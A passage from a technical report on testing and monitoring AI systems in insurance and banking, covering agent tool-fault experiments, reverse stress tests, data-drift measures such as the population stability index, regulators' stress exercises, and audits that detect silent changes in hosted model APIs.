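How long a fault lasts also matters. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) separates faults that an agent can overcome by retrying, such as a brief timeout, from those it can't, such as a suspended account. A test that used only brief faults would make a system with a good retry function look safe against the permanent loss of a supplier.

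The firm should next test delays by slowing the replies down and, in a separate test, returning old replies instantly, since a timer detects only slow replies. Three evenly spaced delays are enough for the fragility test described in the previous section.

To corrupt an input, the firm changes its content but keeps its format. Kraishan moved numbers by 20% to 60%, dropped items from lists and replaced fields. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a design that raises the chance of a fault at each step from 0 to 50% in stages. Such settings are harsher than they look, because the chance of at least one fault grows with the number of steps. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a fault, a five-step task has a 41% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). At 30% per step, the chance is 83%.

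The firm should also give the assistant sources that contradict each other, and run the task set on a different version of the hosted model. A higher average can hide new failures. For example, a new version might complete 91% of 1,000 claims instead of 90% because 70 claims that used to fail now succeed and 60 that used to succeed now fail. If two clean runs of the old version differ by 50 claims in each direction, most of those 60 failures are probably noise. If they differ by only 5, the new version handles some kind of claim worse, and the firm should find out which kind.

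For every fault, the tester should record whether the assistant gave the right answer, declined to answer or gave a wrong answer. Ranking systems by accuracy alone can put the more dangerous one first. Suppose that with a corrupted price list, one assistant gets 80% of claims right and 20% wrong, while another gets 70% right, passes 28% to staff and gets 2% wrong. If a wrong payment costs five times as much as a claim handled by staff, then for every 100 claims, the first assistant's errors cost as much as 100 staff-handled claims, and the second's errors and referrals cost as much as 38.

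The firm should leave its normal monitoring on during the test, so that it also learns which faults set off an alert. Few people seem to have tried this. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 monitoring methods and tools, of which 24 had an offline or controlled evaluation.

Monitoring the assistant's accuracy can easily miss a broken input. If a tenth of claims involve storms, and a faulty weather feed lowers accuracy on those claims from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 87%. A firm that checks 200 claims a day could not distinguish that drop from ordinary variation, even if it knew the right answers immediately. A test with a deliberately broken feed would show that accuracy monitoring misses the fault, and whether a check on the feed itself catches it.

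### Working backwards from an unacceptable outcome

A reverse stress test starts from an outcome the operator could not accept and searches for the smallest disturbance that would cause it. Banking supervisors use this method when they ask a bank to work out what could make its business fail. Ordinary stress tests cover only the disturbances their designers choose, which may be ones the system is known to survive.

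Suppose the insurance firm needs the assistant to complete at least 75% of cases correctly each day. If web search fails for a share f of the day's claims, the assistant completes 90% × (1 − 0.3f) of cases correctly, which falls to 75% when f reaches 0.56. If the weather feed is also down, the assistant starts from 81% instead of 90%, and f has to reach only 0.25. Losing the weather feed therefore more than halves the share of claims with failed searches that the firm can tolerate.

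These breaking points can serve as early-warning levels. If searches normally fail for 1% of claims, and that rises to 15% in a week when the weather feed is unreliable, the firm is still above 75% but has lost most of its margin. An alarm set at 50% search failures would not go off.

Some breaking points can't be calculated, so the firm has to find them by testing. In the earlier example, the assistant got 2% of storm claims wrong when the weather feed ran 20 minutes late and 9% wrong at 30 minutes. If the firm's limit is 5%, it can test a delay of 25 minutes, then keep testing the midpoint of whichever half contains the breaking point. Three tests narrow the breaking point to a 1.25-minute range. This method works only if errors always increase with delay.

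The meaning of "smallest" is less clear when disturbances differ in kind, because minutes of delay and shares of failed searches have no common unit. It makes sense to compare them by how likely each one is. A 25-minute delay that happens every month deserves attention before a search failure that would have to be worse than any on record to cause problems. This comparison requires records of how the services behave in practice, which a stress test does not produce.

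### Agents whose tools fail

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on tool failures in agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which AI agents call tools. The researchers placed a program between the agents and their tools that could alter a reply, delay it, replace it with an error or let the call hang indefinitely. They tested every combination of two models and three agent frameworks (the software that plans steps and passes messages between a model and its tools) on 25 tasks. Each combination ran each task three times with faults, three times without faults, and three times with the program connected but inactive, for a total of 1,350 runs.

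Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on public problem reports. A language model sorted 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 collections of tool software, and two researchers checked a sample of 117 by hand. Of the 14,829 threads that described a failure, 10,393 were about explicit errors. In the resulting mix, 71.2% of faults were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or damaged replies without an error, and 9.7% were delays or calls that never returned.

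With these faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet the agents still finished nearly all their tasks. Depending on the model and framework, they completed between 95% and 100% of runs without faults and between 88% and 97% with them. Among tasks completed under both conditions, the score fell by 57%. An operator who only counted finished tasks would have seen a small drop and missed most of the decline in the score.

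The faults Kraishan tested did much less harm. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the share of tasks that ended in the expected state, from 63.3% to 39.9%. With timeouts, renamed parameters and corrupted values, the share stayed within the range of ordinary variation.

How long the faults lasted probably explains much of the contrast. Kraishan's faults struck once and later calls worked normally, so an agent could recover by trying again. An agent told that a tool is unavailable has little reason to retry, which may be why that fault did more damage. In the mix of faults used by Iannillo and colleagues, 91.3% were permanent. The two experiments also measured different things. Kraishan compared the state of a simulated environment, such as its files and bookings, at the end of each run. If an agent reads a wrong fuel level and reports it to the user, the environment is unchanged and the run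 can count as recovered. Iannillo and colleagues had another language model grade the answers, which is closer to what a user cares about but depends on the grader's judgement.

Using a more capable model did not clearly help in either experiment. Iannillo and colleagues compared open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score under faults, but the results were uncertain enough that a modest effect in either direction is possible.

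Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated a fault as a problem less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Both groups recovered about equally often. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes an agent less alert, because there were only three pairs and the difference in detection was clear mainly in one, but it is a good reason not to assume that reasoning makes an agent more alert.

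In a further test with one of the pairs, Kraishan added an instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected. This made little difference, as the two models noticed 59.6% of the plausible wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Kraishan contrasts this with an experiment by Sun and colleagues (2024), in which a short warning did improve detection. The models in that experiment judged one tool result at a time, on request. A general instruction may have less effect on an agent in the middle of a task, because the agent also has a plan to follow.

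Training may work better than instructions. According to Kraishan, PALADIN, a 2025 project, raised agents' recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86% by training them on examples of tool errors. These errors occurred when a tool ran, so the result may not carry over to wrong values that arrive without an error message.

Iannillo and colleagues found some evidence that the framework matters more than the model. Agents built with the LangChain framework lost 4.26 points on the ten-point scale, and those built with a plan-and-execute framework lost a further 0.93. But the plan-and-execute agents made more tool calls and met 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain, so they may have done worse because they met more faults, not because they handled each one badly.

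The task mattered far more. Scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about computer games, 82% on one that needed a long chain of queries about national parks, and 19% on unit conversion, much of which the agents could do without help. In one run, an agent calculated every conversion from memory and scored 9.3 for task completion.

Agents that skip their tools look robust in a removal test because they don't use the input that the tester has broken. In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from its tools. The same thing happened in 21 of the 450 runs in which the program was connected but inactive, so faults were not the main cause. Skipping a tool may be fine for a question about conversion factors, but an answer about today's exchange rate is then a guess even when every tool works. Before testing any faults, an operator should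 therefore count how often the agent answers without calling a tool it ought to need.

In most of these experiments, agents handled explicit errors much better than wrong values. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios covering 12 types of fault, including timeouts and data a week out of date. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. When agents failed, they usually didn't crash but confidently used wrong tool output without flagging a problem. The models in Kraishan's experiments also noticed explicit errors far more often than wrong values. They detected timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters at almost the same rate, although these faults call for quite different responses. Agents appear to react to the error message itself and to check the content much less reliably.

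Agents often failed to recover even when they noticed a fault. In Kraishan's data, agents that treated the fault as a problem recovered in 55.6% of trials, compared with 55.7% for agents that did not. These rates combine different kinds of fault. When the kind of fault was the same, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but part of that advantage came from differences between the models.

An agent's activity log may contain signs of a fault. After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials. There is no matching figure for clean runs, so this signal's false alarm rate is unknown. Agents used up their limit of 15 tool calls in 23.2% of clean runs and in 24.8% to 31.7% of runs with a fault, so reaching the limit hardly distinguishes faulty runs from clean ones.

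These percentages will soon be out of date. Kraishan's models and the two tested by Iannillo and colleagues were already weaker than the best available when the experiments appeared in October 2026. Operators should use the results as a guide to which faults to test, and measure the rates on their own systems.

### Missing, outdated and contradictory documents

A system that retrieves documents before answering needs its own test, because the right response depends on what is wrong with the documents. For each question, the tester can prepare four versions of the collection: one with the correct document, one without it, one with only an older edition, and one with both editions. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* includes the last two conditions in its set of faults, under the names "stale context" and "contradictory evidence".

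Suppose the claims assistant has to find the price of a replacement windscreen. The current list gives 520 euros and last year's list gives 400. If the assistant has neither list, it should pass the claim to a member of staff. If it has only last year's list, it should notice the date and either give the price with a warning or decline. If it has both, it should use the newer one. If it has two undated lists that disagree, it should report the conflict, because the documents don't show which is right. A tester who scored only whether the assistant answered 520 would mark it down for declining when no correct list was available.

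Comparing the tests also shows where an answer came from. If the assistant gives the right price when the list is missing, the price came from its training or from another source. A price learned in training will eventually go out of date, and the retrieval system will give no signal when it does.

Losing part of an input may be more dangerous than losing all of it. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues described earlier, agents stated a wrong answer as fact more than twice as often when they received truncated data as when the system refused them access. The same can happen when an assistant searches a document collection. An empty result gives it an obvious reason to stop, but if the search returns three of the five clauses that govern a claim, the assistant may have enough text to write a confident answer and no sign that two are missing. A removal test that deletes only whole documents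 would miss this, so the tester should also delete parts of them.

### Exercises for a whole financial sector

Only a joint exercise can show whether a shared backup has enough capacity for all the firms that plan to use it. A firm that tests alone has to assume that it does. If twenty insurers plan to switch to the same search service, and the service has spare capacity for five, each insurer can pass its own test, but fifteen will have no search if all twenty switch at once.

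In January 2026, the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, to run AI-specific stress tests, a kind of joint exercise, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The committee found that neither body conducted AI-specific tests of cyber security or markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

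In April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's view that the Bank was waiting to see what happened (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI. She said the Bank would add AI scenarios to its existing cyber and operational tests, but did not promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank was also working on simulations of whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell at once. At a conference in June, she said that supervisors should test disruptions that hit several firms together, as reported in Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks*.

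The phrase "AI stress test" covers several different dangers. The committee was concerned with market shocks caused by AI. A test could also simulate a collapse in the share prices of AI companies. The Bank of England's current exercise on private markets includes a fall in AI valuations, and AI was among the options for the next one, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). A third kind of test could simulate an attack by criminals who use AI. None of these tests would show what happens to a bank's fraud detector when the provider of its hosted model withdraws or changes the model.

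The closest thing to such a test concerns cloud services. In October 2026, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together financial firms and authorities, simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank of England is running a longer test on a similar scenario. It began in April 2026 and findings are due in summer 2027, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Many hosted models run on the same few clouds, so a disruption of this kind would also take many AI systems offline. But the exercise would only cover models that go offline, not those that stay online and start giving different answers.

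The 2027 test will include a scenario involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Business Quarter says the scenario concerns sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause. The authorities also planned an exercise for December 2026 on how they would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. By the end of November, the committee's call had led to plans for AI scenarios and a completed cloud exercise, but no published results on how financial firms cope with losing an AI service.

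The Bank's operational test is also limited as evidence because firms take part voluntarily and in rotation. It is meant to explore how a disruption spreads through the system, so its findings will probably not show which individual firms are fragile.

### Unforeseen faults and unknown frequencies

A stress test covers only the faults that its designers include. Iannillo and colleagues reduced this problem by taking their faults from real reports, but they still left out truncated replies and changes of format. Silent and passing faults are also likely to be underrepresented in those reports, because people report a fault when they notice it and can reproduce it. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred in the experiment were brief or intermittent, too few to support any conclusion about them.

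Reverse stress tests help a little, because designers start from the damage and ask what could cause it. Causing faults in the live service can help more, because it includes any forgotten scripts and undocumented data feeds that nobody copied into the test version. These faults may harm real customers, so an operator should begin with small ones that it can undo at once.

Stress tests do not measure how often faults will occur. The fault mix in the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues gives the relative frequency of different faults among reported failures, not the chance that a given tool call will fail. The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 therefore shows only how much the average score drops when an agent works under faults. Its average in normal service also depends on the share of tasks that run under such conditions, which the experiment does not establish. The average would be 0.95 × 8.08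 + 0.05 × 3.23, or 7.84, if that share were 5%, and 5.66 if it were half.

The same gap makes it hard to judge how well a stress test works as an early warning. To calculate its hit rate, researchers would have to test many systems, deploy them and see whether those with poor results failed more often. Kraishan, and Iannillo and colleagues, tested agents on benchmark tasks but did not follow them into service, so their results show which systems would suffer most from a given fault but not which will fail first.

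## Monitoring of live systems: data quality, freshness and drift

Stress tests do not show when a fault is about to occur, so the operator also has to monitor the live data and what the system does with them.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by engineers at Google, introduced the idea of an unstable data dependency, an input whose behaviour changes over time, in kind or in amount. Even correcting an input can do harm. If the insurance firm's weather supplier repairs wind gauges that used to read 10% low, a model trained on the low readings will classify ordinary winds as storms. One remedy is for the firm to keep using a saved version of the input until it has tested the new one. This works for a table of postcodes but not for today's weather, because a saved copy of a live feed is soon out of date.

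Sculley and colleagues also recommended leaving out one feature (an input variable of a model) at a time to find those that add little. Such features expose a system to outside changes for almost no benefit. Suppose a model averages the wind speeds from an old supplier and a new one, but would be just as accurate if retrained without the old feed. If the old supplier shuts down and its column fills with zeros, the average for a 100 km/h wind drops to 50 km/h, and the model rejects genuine storm claims.

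### One data feed, stage by stage

Suppose the supplier sends wind speeds every hour. At 6 a.m. the firm's software works out the previous day's highest wind speed in each postcode and saves it in a table. When a storm claim comes in, a statistical model inside the claims assistant looks up the figure and estimates the chance that wind caused the damage. The assistant proposes a payment if the chance is high enough, and staff can overrule it. In the table below, "failure" means the assistant proposes wrong payments.

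| Stage | Signal | Example of a warning | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Schema violations, meaning records that break the agreed format | Wind speeds arrive as text instead of numbers | Leads failure |
| Arrival | Age of the newest record divided by the expected interval | The newest hourly reading is three hours old, a ratio of 3 | Leads failure |
| Preparation | Missing-value rate | 8% of postcodes have no wind speed, up from 2% | Leads failure |
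| Model input | Difference between training data and live data | Typical wind speeds are 40% lower than in training | Accompanies failure |
| Prediction | Shift in predictions | The model accepts 60% of storm claims, down from 80% | Accompanies failure |
| Prediction | Use of fallbacks | The assistant uses stored weather for 30% of claims | Leads failure if the fallback can run out |
| Decision | Human overrides | Staff reverse 12% of proposals, up from 4% | Accompanies or follows failure |

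The lead time comes from the delay between the data's arrival and its use. If faulty records arrive at 2 a.m., a format check gives the firm four hours' warning before the table is due. If the assistant instead queried the supplier for each claim, the same check could still block a wrong payment, but it would give no advance warning.

The firm should calculate the age of data from the time of observation, not the time of delivery, because a supplier with a stuck program may send a new file every hour that contains yesterday's readings. In a working hourly feed, the ratio of the data's age to the expected time between deliveries climbs to about 1 before each delivery and then drops. An alarm set at 1 would go off constantly, while an alarm set at 2 allows for one missed delivery.

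Software that prepares data often fills gaps with an average or the last known value. This makes the missing-value rate zero however bad the feed is, so the firm has to measure the rate before that step. Fallbacks also hide lost inputs. If the assistant can run on stored data for 12 hours, its error rate may still look normal after nine, when only three hours remain.

Overrides depend on staff noticing the error, and the override rate also changes when the firm hires new reviewers or gives them less time per claim. But overrides and other signals from the prediction onward can reveal a change inside a hosted model, which checks on the feed miss because the incoming data stays the same.

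### What teams watch in practice

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the best description of current practice. It draws on seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. In six of the seven sessions, data integrity problems were the dominant type of fault inside the machine-learning systems. These included tables that had not updated, missing or incorrect values, and corrupted data from third parties.

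Yet most teams watched the end of the chain more closely than the beginning. Participants in six sessions said they tracked predictions, and in five they said they tracked the data entering the model at prediction time. Participants reported quality checks on the prepared tables in only three sessions, and on the source data in only two. The teams therefore made most use of signals that tend to change too late to prevent a wrong decision.

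This gap exists partly because separate data-engineering teams often check the tables. But splitting the work between teams makes faults harder to trace. In one session, a participant investigated a drop in the number of predictions and found that an upstream feature was arriving empty. Another session involved a team that had taken a few months to discover that one of its own filters was discarding a quarter of its data.

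The study shows that data faults are common, but not how many come from external inputs, because it counts suppliers' errors together with the firms' own. Leest and colleagues relied on what people said about their work and did not examine alert settings or incident records, so the study gives no hit rates or lead times.

Participants in two sessions complained that extensive monitoring produced many false alarms. One team responded only when several signals changed together, such as a feature's missing-value rate and the distribution of predictions. If two signals each give a false alarm on 10% of days without faults, independently of each other, both will do so on only 1% of those days. But if each independently catches 80% of faults, both will catch only 64%. The team also gets less warning, because it waits until the predictions have changed.

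### The population stability index

Banks have long compared today's loan applicants with those in the data used to build a credit model. The most widely used measure, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, is the population stability index. The operator sorts the values of an input into bins, which may be ranges or categories, and calculates

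PSI = sum over all bins of (live share − reference share) × ln(live share / reference share)

The reference is usually the training data. The index is zero if the shares are identical and positive otherwise. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

These levels can hide a failing feed. Suppose the share of claims without a wind speed rises from 2% to 8%. With two bins, "missing" and "present", the index is

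(0.08 − 0.02) × ln(0.08/0.02) + (0.92 − 0.98) × ln(0.92/0.98) = 0.083 + 0.004 = 0.087

Missing values have quadrupled, but the index is below 0.1. In a batch of 1,000 claims, a 2% rate would produce about 20 missing values, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The firm now has 80, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Other measures would flag the change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe one that takes the largest relative change in any bin, which here is 0.06/0.02, or 3.0. It has the opposite weakness, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% also scores 3.0. They propose another that divides each change by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the reference share, and averages the results, weighted by q. The result here is 0.43, far above their suggested alarm level of 0.1. For something as simple as missing values, though, the firm can just set a limit on the rate itself.

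How much the rise matters depends on where the gaps are. The assistant completes 9 percentage points fewer cases without the weather feed, so if the gaps are scattered, losing the feed for another 6% of claims lowers the completion rate by only about half a point. But if one coastal region accounts for 6% of claims and all its stations have failed, every claim from that region lacks a wind speed, possibly in the week of a storm, while the national rate of missing wind speeds is still about 8%.

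Calculating the index separately for each region would reveal this failure. In the coastal region, the index would be infinite because the "present" bin is empty. General drift detectors often miss such local changes. In tests on artificial data, *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) found that these detectors missed many more shifts when only a small subgroup was affected.

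However, splitting the data makes each batch smaller, and the index is unreliable for small batches. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features. Each day's batch came from the reference data, so there was no drift. The index used ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2.

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
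| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 to 450 | 0 |

With 50 records and ten equal bins, each bin should hold five records but may easily hold two or nine by chance. If the reference sample is large, the average index without drift is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the batch size. That is 9/50, or 0.18, for 50 records, which is already close to the alarm level, and 0.02 for 450 records.

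Singh used only one dataset, so 200 records is not a universal minimum. The results for other detectors also deserve caution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common statistical test, gave at most 0.4 false alarms in 30 days, but at the 5% significance level used, it should give about 1.5 for even a single continuous feature. The published counts are also the same with and without a correction that, according to the paper, substantially reduced them.

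An operator can instead calculate an alarm level for its own batch size. Using the procedure described by Du Pisanie and colleagues, it draws many random batches of that size from the reference distribution, calculates the index for each, and sets the alarm at the value that only 5% of the batches exceed. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5% per test, but a firm that tests 14 inputs a day should still expect 0.7 false alarms a day.

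With very large batches, a statistical test detects changes too small to matter. In an example from the same paper, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so chance alone would rarely produce a change this large, but few lenders would care about it. A useful alarm therefore requires a change that is both unlikely to be chance and large enough to affect decisions.

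The same alert threshold may be too sensitive for one population and not sensitive enough for another. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a drift monitor for models that predict patients' health risks, using the same setting for three groups of patients and 48 artificial shifts. The monitor detected 40 of the shifts and gave 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one group, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The monitor detected shifts an average of 2.5 monitoring periods after they began, and in that time the model would have scored about 3,000 patients.

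### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Drift can mean a change in the inputs (feature drift), in the outputs (prediction drift), or in the relation between the inputs and the right answer (concept drift). Leest and colleagues note in their survey of monitoring research that feature and prediction drift may be harmless, while concept drift usually lowers performance and is hard to detect.

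A large shift in inputs can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose the assistant handles 90% of storm claims and 90% of other claims correctly. In a stormy month, storm claims rise from 10% to 40% of the total. The population stability index is 0.54, more than twice the threshold for a substantial change, but the assistant is still right 90% of the time.

Accuracy can also fall with no visible shift. If the firm starts to cover damage from blocked drains, the claims and the weather look the same as before, but the right answer for some claims has changed. Similarly, if the join that attaches weather data to claims gives each claim the wind speed from another claim's postcode, the overall distribution of wind speeds stays exactly the same and the index is zero, although most of the values are wrong.

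Predictions can also look stable while the inputs are changing. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that changes in two features may push a credit model's estimates in opposite directions, leaving the average risk unchanged. An analyst who watched only the average would miss both changes.

They also describe an input that changes because of an outside party. A credit model treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender checks everybody's record for marketing, which adds an enquiry to each. More people now count as high risk, although nobody has become less likely to repay. The stability index would show the shift but could not distinguish it from a real change in the customers.

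Research on live monitoring focuses on the changes that are easiest to measure. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found that feature drift and prediction drift were among the most frequently monitored properties, while concept drift appeared in only two sources.

### Estimating performance before the outcomes arrive

A lender that predicts defaults over the next 12 months has to wait a year to learn whether its predictions were right. While they wait for outcomes, operators often use drift in inputs and predictions as a stand-in for performance, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 papers. The examples above show why this is risky, but there are better ways to estimate performance.

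One method estimates overall accuracy from past accuracy on each type of case and the current mix of cases. Suppose the assistant has been right on 80% of storm claims and 92% of other claims. When storm claims make up 10% of the total, overall accuracy is 90.8%. If they rise to 40%, the firm can estimate as soon as the claims arrive that accuracy will fall to 87.2%.

Another method estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the claims to which it assigns 70% confidence. For 60 claims at 95% and 40 claims at 70%, the expected number of correct answers is 57 + 28, or 85 out of 100. If the model becomes uncertain about more claims, the estimate falls before any outcome is known.

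Both methods assume that the relation between the inputs and the right answer has not changed, so they can account for a stormy month but not for concept drift. They are also unreliable when a feed is corrupt. If the supplier switches from kilometres to miles per hour without notice, the model may remain just as confident, and its estimated accuracy will then barely change. Naveed and colleagues list the reliability of such substitutes as an open problem.

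Checking a random sample by hand does not depend on that assumption, but in a sample of only a few hundred claims, a small decline is hard to distinguish from random variation.

A system's own actions can prevent anyone from finding out whether its predictions were right. If a fraud detector blocks a payment, nobody may ever learn whether it was fraudulent. Participants in two of the focus groups held by Leest and colleagues dealt with this by making predictions for a small share of cases without acting on them, then comparing those predictions with what happened. In other sessions, participants said that regulation or the risk of losses ruled this out. An insurer, for example, could hardly pay suspicious claims just to test its model.

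### Explaining an alarm with logs and outside events

Context (information from outside the model and its data) can show what caused a drift alarm. The survey by Leest and colleagues gives the example, described earlier, of a drop in visits from younger shoppers, which could come from a marketing campaign, a competitor's sale or a fault in the data.

An engineer can start with the quickest checks. If the table of page visits hasn't updated since yesterday, or the data pipeline's log shows a failed job or a changed format, the pipeline needs repair. If both look normal, the engineer can check the marketing calendar next. A campaign aimed at older shoppers should raise their visits on the day it starts and lower younger shoppers' share of visitors, while the number of younger visitors stays roughly the same. If that number has fallen too, a competitor's sale is more likely, and the engineer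 can confirm it by checking competitors' prices.

Misdiagnosing drift can make a model perform worse. One participant in the focus groups described models that were retrained on data from a short-lived event and performed badly when it ended. Automatic retraining after every drift alarm would repeat this mistake.

Comparing groups of customers also helps. A national holiday, for example, should affect only one country. In one case from the focus groups, predictions shifted in every customer group, though in different ways, which suggested an internal fault. The cause was an outage in an upstream system.

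Most teams had the necessary records but had not connected them to their alarms. One participant said their team tracked every configuration change but did not automatically match those changes with sudden shifts in the data. That team took about two weeks to trace a configuration change in the intake of source data. Participants in only two of the seven sessions reported having diagrams that trace each table back to its sources. One team used such a diagram to quickly find the filter that had reduced its sample.

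For external inputs, the operator also needs a record of events it does not control, such as suppliers' change notices, outages and contract dates. Participants in some sessions said they had no way to track outside events as they happened and relied on analysts to explain unusual data. Matching alarms to events automatically would save time but would also link some alarms to unrelated events. If suppliers' notices arrive on one day in five, about a fifth of alarms will fall on those days by chance.

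### How much of this has been tested in live use

Evidence that monitoring works in practice is thin. Of the 78 sources on methods and tools in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 45 report no formal evaluation. All but three of those 45 come from outside the academic literature, mainly from the websites of monitoring tools. Some cite popularity instead of performance. For example, one supplier claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but that number does not measure the product's hit rate or false alarm rate.

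The review's nine evaluations in live production are more informative, and eight of them appeared in academic publications. But most evaluations in the review measure model accuracy, the speed of the monitoring software or data quality, and few measure whether monitoring helped staff or reduced losses. The review also included methods only if practitioners had developed or used them or there was evidence of real deployment, so its figures describe the tools available to operators rather than all research on drift.

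The most common difficulty, reported in 31 of the 94 sources, was finding the cause of a problem. No source described monitoring the whole system, from data preparation to the final business decision. An operator that buys a monitoring tool is therefore likely to get alarms for only part of the system and will have to connect them to suppliers' data and customers' outcomes itself.

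## Measurements of outside services: silent changes, outages and withdrawal

An operator's own monitoring shows what reaches its system, but not whether one supplier changes or fails more often than another. Researchers have measured this from outside by repeatedly sending hosted models the same questions and by collecting providers' outage records.

Teams that depend on outside models cannot rely on what providers disclose. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model providers on how well they document changes. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general alias currently points to. None publishes enough for an outsider to check that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe. DeepSeek has kept the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024 while moving it through several models.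 The scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not mean that a provider changes its models often.

### Detecting a change from the replies

In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved greatly. GPT-4 did worse partly because it had become less responsive to requests to reason step by step. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that the two versions were openly different, so the study shows how far two versions can differ, not that OpenAI silently changed one of them.

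Measuring accuracy is also a poor way to detect small changes. Providers can cut costs by quantizing a model, or storing its weights with fewer digits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared quantized models with the originals and found that their benchmark scores were generally so close that an auditor with a limited budget could hardly tell the models apart.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text of the replies instead. Their method is a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model. The operator first collects several replies to each of a fixed set of prompts, then repeats this later with the same settings. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, it calculates the share of positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the two sets is

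distance = average match within the old set + average match within the new set − 2 × average match between the sets

Suppose two old replies match at 60% of positions on average, two new ones at 64%, and an old and a new one at 48%. The distance is 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.48, or 0.28. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

To find out whether a distance of 0.28 could be due to chance, the operator repeatedly mixes the old and new replies, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the distance. If only 1% of the random splits give a distance of 0.28 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

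With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median hit rate of 77.4% for quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in their text), at a false alarm rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Replies from eleven endpoints differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights, while fewer than one endpoint would be expected to do so by chance at the 1% false alarm rate they used. Replies from one Perplexity endpoint differed from the original model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's would.

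All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

The audit compared each endpoint with a reference copy, not with its own earlier outputs, so it shows that "the same model" can differ between suppliers. This matters to an operator who plans to switch suppliers in an emergency. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial resellers of hosted models. At one reseller, the replies sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on two sets of difficult questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a reseller as honest, because the test covers only the prompts used.

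A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses ordinary-looking questions and asks each one only once. The auditor has a trusted copy of the model answer each question many times, scores every reply by how predictable its words are to that copy, and ranks the provider's reply among the copy's own. If the models are the same, the provider's replies are equally likely to land at any rank. If too many land near one end, the provider is probably serving something else. The auditor needs a copy of the model and the hardware to run it, so the test does not work for models whose weights are secret.

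### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

A one-dollar test becomes expensive when run every hour. The DailyBench project ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because the runs cost five dollars a day.

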